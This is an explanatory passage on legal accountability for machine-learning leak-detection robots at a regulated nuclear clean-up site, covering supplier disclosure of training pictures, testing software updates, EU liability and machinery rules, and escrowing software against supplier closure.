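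A supplier can have good reasons to keep its training pictures secret, since they may be its main commercial asset or may show another customer's site. The supplier and the dutyholder could agree to let an independent assessor inspect the pictures in confidence. They should agree on this before the dutyholder buys the robot, because after an accident the supplier's lawyers may advise it to say as little as possible. If the supplier refuses any inspection, the dutyholder has to find other evidence or buy a different robot, since it can't pass its legal accountability to a supplier that won't explain its product.

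A court can sometimes force disclosure, but this is slow and depends on the evidence still existing. In a Florida lawsuit over a fatal 2019 crash, Tesla said it did not have key data from the car, but an expert for the plaintiffs recovered it, the Washington Post reported in August 2025. That month a jury assigned a third of the responsibility to Tesla and two-thirds to the driver, and Tesla contested the verdict. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a court must presume that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose evidence the court has ordered it to produce.

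The leak also came six weeks after a software update. ONR wants contracts with suppliers to provide for secure, traceable updates. The site could test this update by running the old and new versions on the same 100 pictures of known leaks. If the old version recognised 95 and the new one 88, the update made the classifier worse at recognising leaks, and whoever approved it should explain why. If both versions missed the leak under the pipe, the update probably wasn't the cause.

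EU law also divides responsibility for updates. Under the Product Liability Directive, manufacturers can remain liable for defects that arise after the sale if they still control the software, including defects caused by an update or by the lack of one needed for safety. Under the Machinery Regulation, a company that makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's obligations for it. A site that retrained the classifier on its own pictures might take on those obligations if the change created a new hazard or increased an existing risk enough to need new protective measures.

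Neither law helps much if the supplier has gone out of business, which is a realistic concern in clean-up work that lasts for decades. The dutyholder might then have to answer for a decision made by software that nobody is left to explain. To reduce this risk, the site can ask the supplier to deposit the software, training data and test results with a third party, which would release them if the supplier closed.
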